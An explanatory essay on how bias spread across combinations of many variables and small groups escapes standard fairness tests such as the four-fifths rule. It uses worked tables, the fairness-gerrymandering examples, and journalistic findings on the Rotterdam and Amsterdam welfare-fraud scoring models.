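# Bias spread across many variables and small groups, and why standard fairness tests miss it

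## Group fairness tests and the kind of bias they miss

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, extra care or bail. Such a model learns from records of past cases and gives each new person a score, usually an estimate of how likely that person is to repay, do the job well or commit another crime. To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, such as 0.5, and a rule for applying it, such as accepting everyone who scores above it.

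These decisions can be unfair, often because the records are unfair. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) gives the example of a university whose administrators consistently undervalued women. A model that learns from their decisions will probably undervalue women too. To detect such bias, auditors pick a protected attribute and check whether the model's results are equal, on average, across the groups that differ in it. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. A single-attribute test handles one protected attribute at a time, for example by comparing women with men, then Black applicants with white applicants.

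Single-attribute tests are suited to detecting bias against one large group. But a model with many inputs can also disadvantage many small groups of people through combinations of those inputs, while its averages for women and men stay equal. Standard tests are poor at finding this kind of bias, called diffuse bias.

### The basic measures on one table

Suppose an employer uses a model to choose whom to interview. Fifty men and fifty women apply. The model estimates each applicant's chance of doing the job well. To keep the arithmetic simple, it gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2. The employer interviews everyone who scores above 0.5.

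| Group | Score | Decision | Applicants | Would do the job well | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.8 | interview | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Men | 0.2 | reject | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Women | 0.8 | interview | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Women | 0.2 | reject | 25 | 5 | 20 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. It is 30 out of 50, or 60%, for the men and 25 out of 50, or 50%, for the women. Statistical parity is the requirement that selection rates be equal across groups, and this model violates it by ten percentage points. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, write the gap for a group *S* as

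$$\mathrm{SP}(S) = P(\text{selected} \mid \text{in } S) - P(\text{selected} \mid \text{not in } S)$$

which gives −0.10 for the women. Perfect parity is zero.

Selection rates don't measure whether decisions were right, so some fairness tests compare error rates instead. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted property whom the model wrongly labels as having it. Of the 22 men who would not do the job well, 6 get an interview, a false positive rate of 27%. For the women it is 5 out of 25, or 20%. The model also makes the opposite mistake, rejecting 4 of 28 suitable men (14%) and 5 of 25 suitable women (20%). Equalized odds requires both error rates to be equal across groups. The model fails this test too, and both gaps favour the men, since unsuitable men are more likely than unsuitable women to get an interview and suitable men are less likely than suitable women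 to be rejected.

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs among people given each prediction. Of the people who score 0.8, 24 out of 30 men and 20 out of 25 women would do well, which is 80% in both cases. Among those with the lower score, exactly 20% of each sex would do well, so the model is perfectly calibrated for both men and women.

The same hundred decisions pass one test and fail two because 56% of the men in the table would do the job well, but only 50% of the women. Buyl and De Bie explain that when groups differ in this way, no model can be calibrated and also have equal error rates, except in trivial cases. Statistical parity and equalized odds are also incompatible under this condition. The best-known dispute of this sort concerned COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Both sides were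 right. Critics pointed out that it wrongly predicted reoffending far more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and its defenders replied that it was equally calibrated for both.

A real employer would also lack some of the data behind the last two columns of the table, because it never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed. In other fields, the recorded outcome may itself be biased. Police records, for example, show who was arrested, which is a poor guide to who committed a crime if officers patrol one neighbourhood more than another. Selection rates require only the decisions themselves, and US employment law starts with them.

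### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines (EEOC, 2024) contain the most widely known numerical test of fairness. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one to get the impact ratio. The agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning a substantially lower rate of selection.

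For the women in the table, the impact ratio is 50% divided by 60%, or 0.83, so the employer passes. If the employer had interviewed 23 women instead of 25, the ratio would have been 0.77 and it would have failed. Researchers who test models also use this threshold, sometimes restating it as a gap of 20 percentage points, as Ferrara and colleagues do. The two versions are not equivalent. If an employer hires 2% of men and 1% of women, the gap is only one percentage point, but the impact ratio is 0.5.

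The agencies never meant the ratio to settle a case alone. In the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines they call it a rule of thumb, a way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies, and they pair it with a test of statistical significance. That second test measures how easily chance could have produced the gap. One common version divides the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that luck alone tends to produce in a sample of that size:

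$$z = \frac{0.60 - 0.50}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.60 \times 0.40}{50} + \dfrac{0.50 \times 0.50}{50}}} \approx \frac{0.10}{0.099} \approx 1.0$$

If the model selected women and men at the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large would occur about 31% of the time. The usual cut-off is 5%, which corresponds to a *z* of 1.96. The employer therefore passes the significance test as well as the ratio test.

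If ten times as many people apply and the selection rates stay the same, the ratio is still 0.83, but the standard error shrinks to 0.031 and *z* rises to 3.2. Chance would produce such a gap only about once in 700 samples. Under the guidelines, a gap that clears the four-fifths threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", so the larger employer may have to justify it. The EEOC gives the example of a rule against hiring anyone with an arrest record. If such a rule excludes 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide, the pass rates are 90% and 96% and the ratio is 0.94, well above four-fifths. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is very large and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be excluded.

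When groups are small, a single hire can make an employer fail the four-fifths test. If an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio of selection rates is 0.75, which fails. But if the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black selection rate would have been higher than the white rate. The agencies would not act on such a result without further evidence.

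The guidelines require employers to keep records by sex and by a short list of races and ethnic groups. Employers generally don't have to calculate impact for groups that make up less than 2% of the relevant labour force or applicants. The guidelines don't cover age or disability, because other statutes govern them. Employers first examine the selection process as a whole, and if it shows no adverse impact, they usually don't have to examine its separate steps, which might include a scoring model.

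The agencies said explicitly that employers have no obligation to compare combinations of attributes, such as white men, white women, Black men and Black women. They reasoned that a neutral and objective procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex is "unlikely to have an impact against a subgroup". A subgroup is the set of people who share a given combination of attribute values, such as Black women over 50. The agencies added that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination. Their guess was reasonable for a typing test or a height requirement. It is much less safe for a model that combines hundreds of inputs, and the totals for each sex and each race are not enough to check it.

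The rule's legal future is in doubt. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they expose employers to liability for unequal results regardless of intent, and so push them towards decisions based on race. It also noted that the guidelines were still in effect. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The opinion does not change the underlying statute, and workers can still bring their own claims under it and under state law.

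### What makes a bias diffuse

Diffuse bias is unjustified disadvantage that depends on combinations of several variables and falls on many small groups. Because it depends on combinations, no single variable reveals it. A group counts as small if its results barely move the average of any large group to which its members belong, though there is no fixed cutoff. The disadvantage must also be unjustified. If people with a particular combination did the job as poorly as their scores implied, the low scores would be accurate, and calling them biased would require a separate argument.

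Four cases show where the boundary runs.

When a model marks down all women, one variable predicts the disadvantage and half the population suffers it, so the bias is neither spread across many variables nor limited to a small group. Any comparison of women with men will reveal it, given a reasonable sample.

A model can also use one postcode as a stand-in for race. This bias is harder to detect by inspecting the model, because race is not among the inputs. But it still comes from a single variable and disadvantages a single racial group, so an auditor who knows the applicants' race will find it by comparing selection rates.

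Diffuse bias is most easily confused with random error. Every model makes mistakes, and in any one batch of applicants some small group will do badly by chance. In a new batch with the same characteristics, random errors will affect other groups and average out, while a bias will affect the same group again.

The last model marks down older single mothers who moved house recently. Older women in general do fine under it, and so do single mothers and people who have just moved. Only the combination draws the low score. Statisticians call this an interaction effect, the part of a subgroup's disadvantage that is not the sum of the effects of its separate attributes. (A model that took off a few points for being a woman and a few more for being over 50 would hurt older women most, but each deduction would show up in its own single-attribute test.)

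The group is also tiny. Suppose half of 10,000 applicants are women, a fifth of the women are over 50, a tenth of those are raising children alone, and a tenth of those moved in the past year. That leaves ten people. If the model rejects all ten when it would otherwise have selected five, the selection rate for women falls from 50% to 49.9%. If the rate for men is 50%, the impact ratio is 0.998. The Uniform Guidelines give no reason to look more closely either, because sex is the only one of the four characteristics they cover.

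This last case is the diffuse one. The group has only ten people, but "diffuse" refers to all such groups in one model, including perhaps a dozen young men with foreign degrees and a gap in employment, and other combinations that no one has listed. Together, these groups could make up a large share of all applicants.

### What group tests do well and where they can fail

Group tests are still useful. An auditor needs only each applicant's group and the decision, not access to the model, which its owner may want to keep secret. Anyone with the same counts will get the same ratio. Averaging over a large group also reveals many small harms that would be invisible one at a time. Buyl and De Bie say this extra statistical power makes group fairness far more practical to measure than fairness between individuals. The main practical drawback is that someone has to record each person's race or sex,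 which people are often reluctant to disclose.

Group tests are also directly relevant to law. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, US courts have recognised claims of "disparate impact", in which a seemingly neutral practice falls more harshly on one group. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, the claimant must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. A gap in selection rates is natural evidence for the first step, though the claimant must also tie it to a specific practice. In 2023, the EEOC applied the four-fifths rule to AI hiring tools. According to the law firm Littler, the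 guidance gave an example in which a tool advanced 48 of 80 men and 12 of 40 women, the same counts that the agencies had used for white and Black applicants four decades earlier.

The method can miss diffuse bias in four ways, though. A model can favour some women and disadvantage others, so that women as a whole are selected as often as men. An auditor who pools separate decisions, such as hiring for different jobs, can miss disparities that offset each other. In a group of a dozen people, even a severe disparity may be impossible to tell from chance. Finally, auditors don't calculate selection rates for groups they haven't thought to name, which leaves companies in the position described by a tech worker whom Buyl and De Bie quote: "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online".

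## How a model with many inputs comes to disadvantage small groups

A model can learn from past decisions to mark down older single mothers who moved recently, even if nobody wrote a rule against them. It can also infer a protected attribute by combining inputs that are each only weakly related to it, or make more mistakes about people who are rare in its training data. Journalists have examined two welfare models, in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, closely enough to check these explanations against real systems.

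### Rules in which one variable matters only alongside another

The simplest scoring model adds up points. Each input has a fixed weight, so having moved house costs every applicant the same amount. A decision tree asks a series of questions instead, and each answer determines the next question. Here is a small tree for scoring job applicants:

```
Moved house in the past year?
├── no  → score 0.6
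└── yes → Raising children alone?
          ├── no  → score 0.6
          └── yes → score 0.3
```

Neither raising children alone nor having moved changes the score by itself. Only someone who answers yes to both questions gets 0.3.

To find these questions, a training program tests many candidates on past records, keeps the one whose answers best separate good outcomes from bad, and repeats the search within each branch. Suppose 60% of past employees got good ratings, but only 30% of lone parents who had just moved did. If one in ten movers is a lone parent and the other movers match the 60% average, 57% of all movers got good ratings, so moving looks almost irrelevant until a second question isolates the lone parents. That second question makes the tree fit the records better, whether or not the managers who gave the ratings were fair.

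Large systems often add up hundreds of trees. In gradient boosting, the program trains each new tree to correct the errors that the earlier ones left, so many narrow corrections accumulate in the final score. Neural networks can represent the same kind of rule with arithmetic. One unit in a network might compute

$$\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

where $x_1$ is 1 for people who moved and $x_2$ is 1 for lone parents. The result is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. If a later layer subtracts this number from the score, only people with both traits lose points.

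Requiring a yes-or-no answer can make things worse for people whose outcome is less common among those with the same combination of characteristics. In *Mitigating Subgroup Unfairness in Machine Learning Classifiers*, Lin, Gupta and Jagadish trained a decision tree on records of defendants whom COMPAS had scored. Of the 1,279 defendants aged 25 to 45 with more than three earlier offences, 882 had reoffended and 397 had not. If a tree has to give all of them the same label, it makes the fewest mistakes by predicting that everyone will reoffend, which is wrong for the 397. Their tree came close to this, with a false positive rate of 96.5% in this subgroup, compared with 27.6% overall.

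Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to skewed data collection because only about 39% of people in neighbouring subgroups had reoffended, but their figures can't show that this is the cause. People with many earlier offences may reoffend more often, in which case the data are accurate and the harm comes from applying one label to a mixed group. But the tree would have behaved the same way if police had watched this subgroup more closely.

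### Many weak clues to a protected attribute

Developers often leave protected attributes out of a model. This achieves little if the remaining inputs reveal them, and those inputs can be much weaker indicators than a postcode.

Suppose two groups, A and B, are the same size, and each of a set of yes/no variables is true for 55% of A and 45% of B. Within each group the variables are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict another. Guessing someone's group from a single variable works 55% of the time. With more variables, the best method is to count the true ones and guess A if they make up more than half.

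| Variables | Average count in A | Average count in B | Typical spread within a group | Groups guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 55% |
| 20 | 11 | 9 | 2.2 | 67% |
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 5.0 | 84% |
| 300 | 165 | 135 | 8.6 | 96% |

The distance between the two averages grows in proportion to the number of variables, *n*, but the spread within each group grows only with the square root of *n*. The share of correct guesses is therefore roughly Φ(0.1√*n*), where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of the area under a bell curve to the left of the point *z* standard deviations above its mean.

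If past decisions treated group A worse than group B, a score that falls as the count rises will match those decisions better. Training will therefore tend to produce such a score, even if it isn't aimed at identifying anyone's group.

Real inputs overlap, so 300 of them usually reveal less than 300 independent ones would, and 300 versions of the same question reveal no more than one. But some real inputs are far stronger clues than 55 against 45.

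When a group is small, the clues also point to many people outside it. Suppose A has only 100 members in a population of 10,000. With 300 variables, about 96 members of A have a count above 150, but so do about 400 of the other 9,900 people. A penalty on high counts would fall on nearly everyone in A and on about four times as many people who resemble them. An auditor who checked the penalised applicants would find that most of them didn't belong to A.

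### Few examples of rare combinations

A model can also treat people with a rare combination of traits badly even when the records contain no prejudice, because it has few examples of them to learn from. Each added yes/no variable doubles the number of possible combinations, and 20 variables allow just over a million. Most of these will have no training examples, so the model has to extrapolate from people who are only partly similar.

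Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, built an artificial world simple enough to calculate what happens. It has two groups, and each person is a list of *d* numbers, *x*. A separate rule for each group *c* determines the correct label:

$$y = \operatorname{sign}\left(\frac{W_c \cdot x}{\sqrt{d}} + b_c\right)$$

Here $W_c$ is a list of weights, one for each number in *x*, and $b_c$ is a constant. The trained model has the same form, but its input doesn't include group membership, and it must use a single set of weights for both groups. The researchers could vary the share of cases from each group, how much its members differ from one another, how similar the two correct rules are, and the number of training cases per input. They used a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but its predictions matched their simulations. They measured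 bias by dividing the model's accuracy on one group by its accuracy on the other.

The ratio fell below 0.8 when one group supplied few of the cases and its correct rule differed from the other group's. A single set of weights can't fit both rules exactly, so it fits the larger group's more closely. The smaller group could do much worse even when the same rule was correct for everyone. This happened when the features that distinguished the groups were also correlated with the label, and the effect was stronger when data were scarce.

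Collecting equal numbers of examples from each group didn't always help, since a group whose members vary more needs more examples. Training a separate model for each group tended to hurt the smaller group, because its model could no longer learn from the other group's cases. The exceptions were groups with very different rules and very small datasets.

The calculation covers only two groups and straight-line rules, so it can't directly represent the combinations of inputs a decision tree uses. But people who share a rare combination are like the smaller group in the calculation, and their share of the data may be close to zero.

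### Rotterdam

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients, too many to interview regularly. From 2017 (2018, according to the city) to 2021, the city used a model to rank them by their risk of breaking the rules and investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores each year, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Officials checked bank statements in some investigations and made home visits in others, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes.

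The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model, which added up the outputs of 500 decision trees of up to nine questions each. Its 315 inputs included age, sex, neighbourhood, relationships and language skills, as well as caseworkers' opinions of people's appearance and attitude.

The model was trained on data about people whom the city had already investigated, some chosen at random, others after anonymous tips or in sweeps of particular groups. About half of these people had broken a rule, deliberately or not, compared with about 21% in a random sample. A representative dataset would have contained about 880 people under 27, but this one had 52. Yet age was by far the most important input, and younger people got higher risk scores.

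Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model file after nearly two years of requests. The city refused to release the training data, then accidentally disclosed it in the code behind some charts. To test the effect of sex, the journalists made two copies of the data, one with everyone set to male and the other with everyone set to female, and ran both through the model. Since nothing else differed, any change in a person's score came from changing the recorded sex. They counted a score as high if it would have ranked in the top tenth of the original dataset. To test traits together, they made a copy of the data for each combination of the traits they had chosen.

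| Comparison | How much more often the first group scored high |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.25 times |
| Poor and strong Dutch | 2.22 times |
| Mothers with money problems and men with the opposite traits | almost 3 times |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | more than 5 times |

When the journalists gave everyone in the data the traits of a migrant mother, more than 26% scored high instead of 10%. They estimated that the cut-off for the city's actual recipients was lower, and at that cut-off nearly 50% scored high. They also gave everyone the traits of an Arabic-speaking man with poor Dutch who shared a home with three others in Delfshaven, a district where most residents have a migrant background. With those traits, more than 16% scored high.

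The language result is a real example of clues adding up. About 20 inputs measured some aspect of a person's Dutch or other languages. The most influential input recorded whether the person had passed the city's language requirement, and changing it alone made a high score about 1.5 times as likely. Changing all the measures of Dutch proficiency together made a high score 2.22 times as likely. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination by origin.

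The evidence for interactions is weaker than the fivefold gap suggests. Being a woman added 0.022 to the average score of people without children and 0.018 to that of parents, so motherhood did not deepen the penalty for being a woman. The high-scoring profiles may largely be the result of separate penalties added together. The 315 inputs form 49,455 pairs and more than five million sets of three, even before counting the values each input can take. The journalists couldn't test every combination, so they built the profiles from traits that already raised scores individually. They would therefore have missed traits that raised scores only in combination.

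The journalists also lacked the results of the investigations in the training data, so they couldn't tell whether migrant mothers broke the rules as often as their scores implied. Their experiment showed that the model penalised these traits, but not how much of the penalty was unjustified.

Rotterdam accepted the findings and said its own tests had produced similar ones. It said it had changed the model's inputs four times and had withdrawn the model in 2021 because it couldn't remove the bias. The city's Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam) had warned that year, in *gekleurde technologie*, that inputs such as low literacy could act as proxies and that the safeguards were inadequate. The city later agreed that its language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it pointed out that some people born in Rotterdam also struggle to read.

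Officials still defended the model as useful, reporting in Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) that from 2018 to 2021 it had led to more terminated benefits and repayments than random selection. According to internal documents that Lighthouse Reports obtained, the improvement was 50%. If random checks find a violation in 21% of cases, the model's rate would be about 32%, and roughly two thirds of the people it selected would have done nothing wrong.

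*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that the city could have noticed the problem by reading the list of inputs. It points to inputs such as the number of children, the length of the current relationship and a mother's age when she first gave birth. The city kept those three in 2021 when it removed sex and several language measures. A mother's age at her first birth had slightly more influence on the score than sex, and it plainly carries information about sex. Reading the list works well for an input like this, but it is much less likely to reveal a group that can be identified only by combining a hundred weak clues.

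### Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, assessed new welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigation, a decision caseworkers had previously made. It used 15 inputs, including applicants' assets, their earlier benefits and the number of addresses they had on file. The designers left out sex, age and nationality, along with obvious proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that usually fits a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, sometimes with extra terms for selected pairs of inputs. This lets officials see how much each input contributed to a score.

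The training data came from 3,400 earlier investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city then ran the model on about eleven months of past applications, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This provided what Rotterdam had withheld, a count of correct and incorrect flags for each group. Lighthouse Reports obtained these counts and calculated several measures for the original model:

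| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of those with sound applications wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose the second measure. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man than a woman. The disparity is reversed in the last row of the table, where flags on Dutch applicants were mistaken more often than flags on non-Dutch applicants.

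To correct the bias by nationality, the developers reweighted the training data so that past cases no longer counted equally. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and more to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion, a link the model could learn through other inputs. In the next test, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished.

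But full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the reweighting increased the difference. The city hadn't checked for this. The reweighting also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found the same kind of conflict in their artificial world, where each fairness measure was best at a different set of weights. One set nearly satisfied several measures at once, but it sharply reduced accuracy for both groups.

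Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that even if reweighting reduced bias against migrants overall, the model could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. He added that such biases would be hard to detect. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had already called for the project to end.

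The city went ahead. It wrote in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did. In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The bias had now reversed, and the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at picking the right ones.

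Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for flagging was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal. The mix of applicants may have changed. Chance may also have contributed, since each group of wrongly flagged people made up only a fraction of the 1,600 applications.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others wanted about another year to refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The work cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and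 Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said in the article that the Pulitzer Center republished that this too was a decision in favour of a biased process.

### Whether fewer and clearer inputs are enough

Amsterdam's design closed off some routes to bias. In the example with two equal groups, 15 weak clues identify a person's group correctly 65% of the time, compared with 96% for 315 clues. Amsterdam also had about 227 training cases per input, while Rotterdam had about 40. Amsterdam's model mostly adds up separate curves, so it can't learn a penalty that applies only to people with four particular traits.

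These advantages didn't prevent the bias against non-Western applicants. A single input can be a strong clue to a person's background, and recent migrants may well differ from other residents in how many addresses they have had. A simple model can also disadvantage a small group because it can't learn exceptions. Suppose that having several addresses usually points to an error in an application, but not for people who have fled a violent partner. A model that adds the same points for addresses to everyone's score will overestimate the risk of error for this group. Allowing more complex rules might not help, since even 15 yes/no inputs have 32,768 possible combinations, nearly ten times the number of cases in Amsterdam's training data.

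Transparency has a similar limit, because an official who reads Smart Check's curves can see how many points an extra address adds but not which residents tend to have extra addresses. The city discovered the bias by counting the mistakes for each group after investigators rechecked applications. Rotterdam's more complicated model could have been tested the same way if Rotterdam had released the model's outcomes.

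The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because one city scored existing recipients and the other new applicants, and they used different kinds of model as well as different numbers of inputs. It refutes the claim that a short, readable list of inputs guarantees fairness, but it doesn't show that such a list is useless. It also didn't test de Zwart's warning, because the counts that Amsterdam shared covered sex, three age limits, two divisions by citizenship and two kinds of parenthood separately, with no combinations such as migrant women.

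Rotterdam planned to use some of the same remedies in a successor model. According to Gemeente Rotterdam, the new model would be a "glass box" whose scores officials could explain to each person. It would learn only from recipients the city had picked at random, which removes the distortion from tips and sweeps but leaves fewer examples of rare combinations. Analysts would check every input against protected attributes such as sex, nationality and ethnic origin, and drop any with a correlation of 0.3 or more. Each of the 300 variables in the 55-to-45 example has a correlation of only 0.10 with group membership, so all of them would pass this check, even though together they identify the group 96% of the time.

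The city planned a second check that could catch this. Before using the model, officials would compare the people it selected with all welfare recipients by sex, origin and the other protected attributes. If 40% of recipients were women, 40% of those selected should be women. This would expose a model that had inferred sex from other variables and penalised all women. But if officials checked one attribute at a time, they would miss a model that selected too many migrant women and non-migrant men, and correspondingly too few migrant men and non-migrant women. The overall shares of women and of migrants would both still be right.

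## Models that treat each group equally and combinations of groups unequally

Rotterdam's planned check could miss a model that selected too many migrant women and too few migrant men. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives the most extreme version of this problem. In its example, a population is split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A model approves all the Black men and white women and rejects everyone else.

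| Approval rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares women with men, and then Black with white applicants, gets an impact ratio of exactly 1 both times. A larger sample won't reveal the bias, because neither comparison has a gap.

Differences in error rates can cancel out in the same way. Suppose half of the people in each of the four groups would repay a loan. Among those who wouldn't, the model approves all the Black men and white women, and none of the Black women or white men. The false positive rate is then 50% for each race and each sex, but 100% for Black men and 0% for Black women. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, by analogy with drawing electoral districts to favour one party. They use the term whether the result is deliberate or accidental.

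This particular rule works only because the groups are the same size. If 20% of applicants were Black, it would approve 20% of men and 80% of women, and any test by sex would catch it. But less extreme rates can cancel out in a population of any make-up. Take 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 are Black:

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Black women | 100 | 10 | 10% |
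| White men | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| White women | 400 | 240 | 60% |

The overall approval rate is again 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants. Each combination of race and sex has 40 more or 40 fewer approvals than it would at a 50% rate. Those 40 approvals equal 10% of the white women but 40% of the Black women, so the smaller groups have more extreme rates.

An exact balance like this is unlikely to arise by accident, but a partial balance is enough to shrink a gap until it passes the four-fifths test. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard training methods to real data.

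### Why testing every pair is not enough

Testing pairs of attributes would expose both of these models, but it can miss unequal treatment of combinations of three. Suppose we add age to race and sex, half of each group is over 50, and a model approves people who have exactly one or all three of these characteristics: being a woman, being Black and being over 50.

| Approval rate | Under 50 | Over 50 | All ages |
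|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| White women | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Black men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Black women | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The last column shows that every combination of race and sex has an approval rate of 50%. So does every combination of sex and age, and of race and age. Among women under 50, for instance, the model approves all the white women and none of the Black women. The disparity appears only in a test of all three attributes together, where each group's approval rate is either 0% or 100%.

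This happens because fixing two characteristics leaves the third free to vary, and changing the third turns an odd count into an even one or the reverse. The argument holds for any number of characteristics. With ten, an auditor could test every combination of nine and get 50% each time.

Testing combinations of every length soon becomes impractical, as the journalists found in Rotterdam. Ten yes/no attributes already define 59,048 groups.

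No lender would write the odd-number rule, and a decision tree that adds one question at a time would struggle to find it, since no first question improves the fit. The example shows only that equal rates for all pairs don't imply equal rates for triples. Data is needed to determine how often real models come close to following such a rule.

### Disadvantages that add up and disadvantages specific to a combination

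When Black women do worse than white men, separate penalties for sex and race may have added up, or there may be an interaction effect, a penalty for the combination itself. Writers on fairness call both situations intersectional. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, separate them with a formula for the interaction effect:

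$$\Delta = P(\text{Black women}) - P(\text{white women}) - P(\text{Black men}) + P(\text{white men})$$

Here *P* is a group's selection rate. The formula takes the gap between Black and white women and subtracts the gap between Black and white men. If race makes the same difference to both sexes, the result is zero.

The next table applies it to three models, again with four groups of equal size.

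| | Added penalties | Penalty for Black women only | Kearns and colleagues' example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| White women | 52% | 60% | 100% |
| Black men | 52% | 60% | 100% |
| Black women | 44% | 44% | 0% |
| All women / all men | 48% / 56% | 52% / 60% | 50% / 50% |
| Interaction effect, in percentage points | 0 | −16 | −200 |

When the penalties for race and sex add together, the calculation is 44 − 52 − 52 + 60 = 0. When only Black women are penalized, it is 44 − 60 − 60 + 60 = −16. An auditor who looked only at impact ratios could hardly tell the two models apart. The ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.86 in the first model and 0.87 in the second, and the ratios of Black people's rate to white people's are the same, so both models pass the four-fifths rule. Both fail if the auditor compares Black women with white men, because that ratio is 0.73.

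The difference matters when a developer tries to repair the model. Suppose the developer raises the rate by 8 points for all women and by another 8 for all Black applicants. If the model had separate race and sex penalties that added together, all four groups end up at 60%. If it penalized only Black women, white women and Black men rise to 68%, while Black women reach 60%, the same as white men. Women and men now both average 64%, as do Black and white applicants, so the single-attribute tests show no disparity. But the interaction effect is still −16 points, and the correction has produced a mild version of the cancellation that Kearns and colleagues described.

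A weakness of the formula is that it measures penalties in percentage points. Suppose the rates are 40% for white men, 20% for white women, 20% for Black men and 10% for Black women. Being a woman halves the rate for both races, and being Black halves it for both sexes, so when measured by ratios, as in the four-fifths rule, the combination adds no further penalty. In percentage points, the interaction effect is 10 − 20 − 20 + 40 = +10, so Black women appear better off than the separate penalties would predict. Both scales are valid, but an auditor has to choose one before claiming that a disadvantage is specific to a combination.

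An interaction effect is also harder to measure than a gap between two groups. With four equally large groups and similar selection rates, its standard error is twice that of the gap between women and men, so an auditor needs four times as many people to measure it with the same precision.

Some interaction effects are large enough that these difficulties hardly matter. Kong's *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022) cites Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 test of facial analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The error rates were between 20.8% and 34.7% for Black women, but at most 7.1% for white women and 12.0% for Black men. The lowest rate for Black women was 1.7 points above the sum of the highest rates for the other two groups, so Black women's errors exceeded the combined penalties for race and gender by at least that much. Single-attribute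 tests would also have found a problem here, because the software was worse on women and on darker-skinned people overall.

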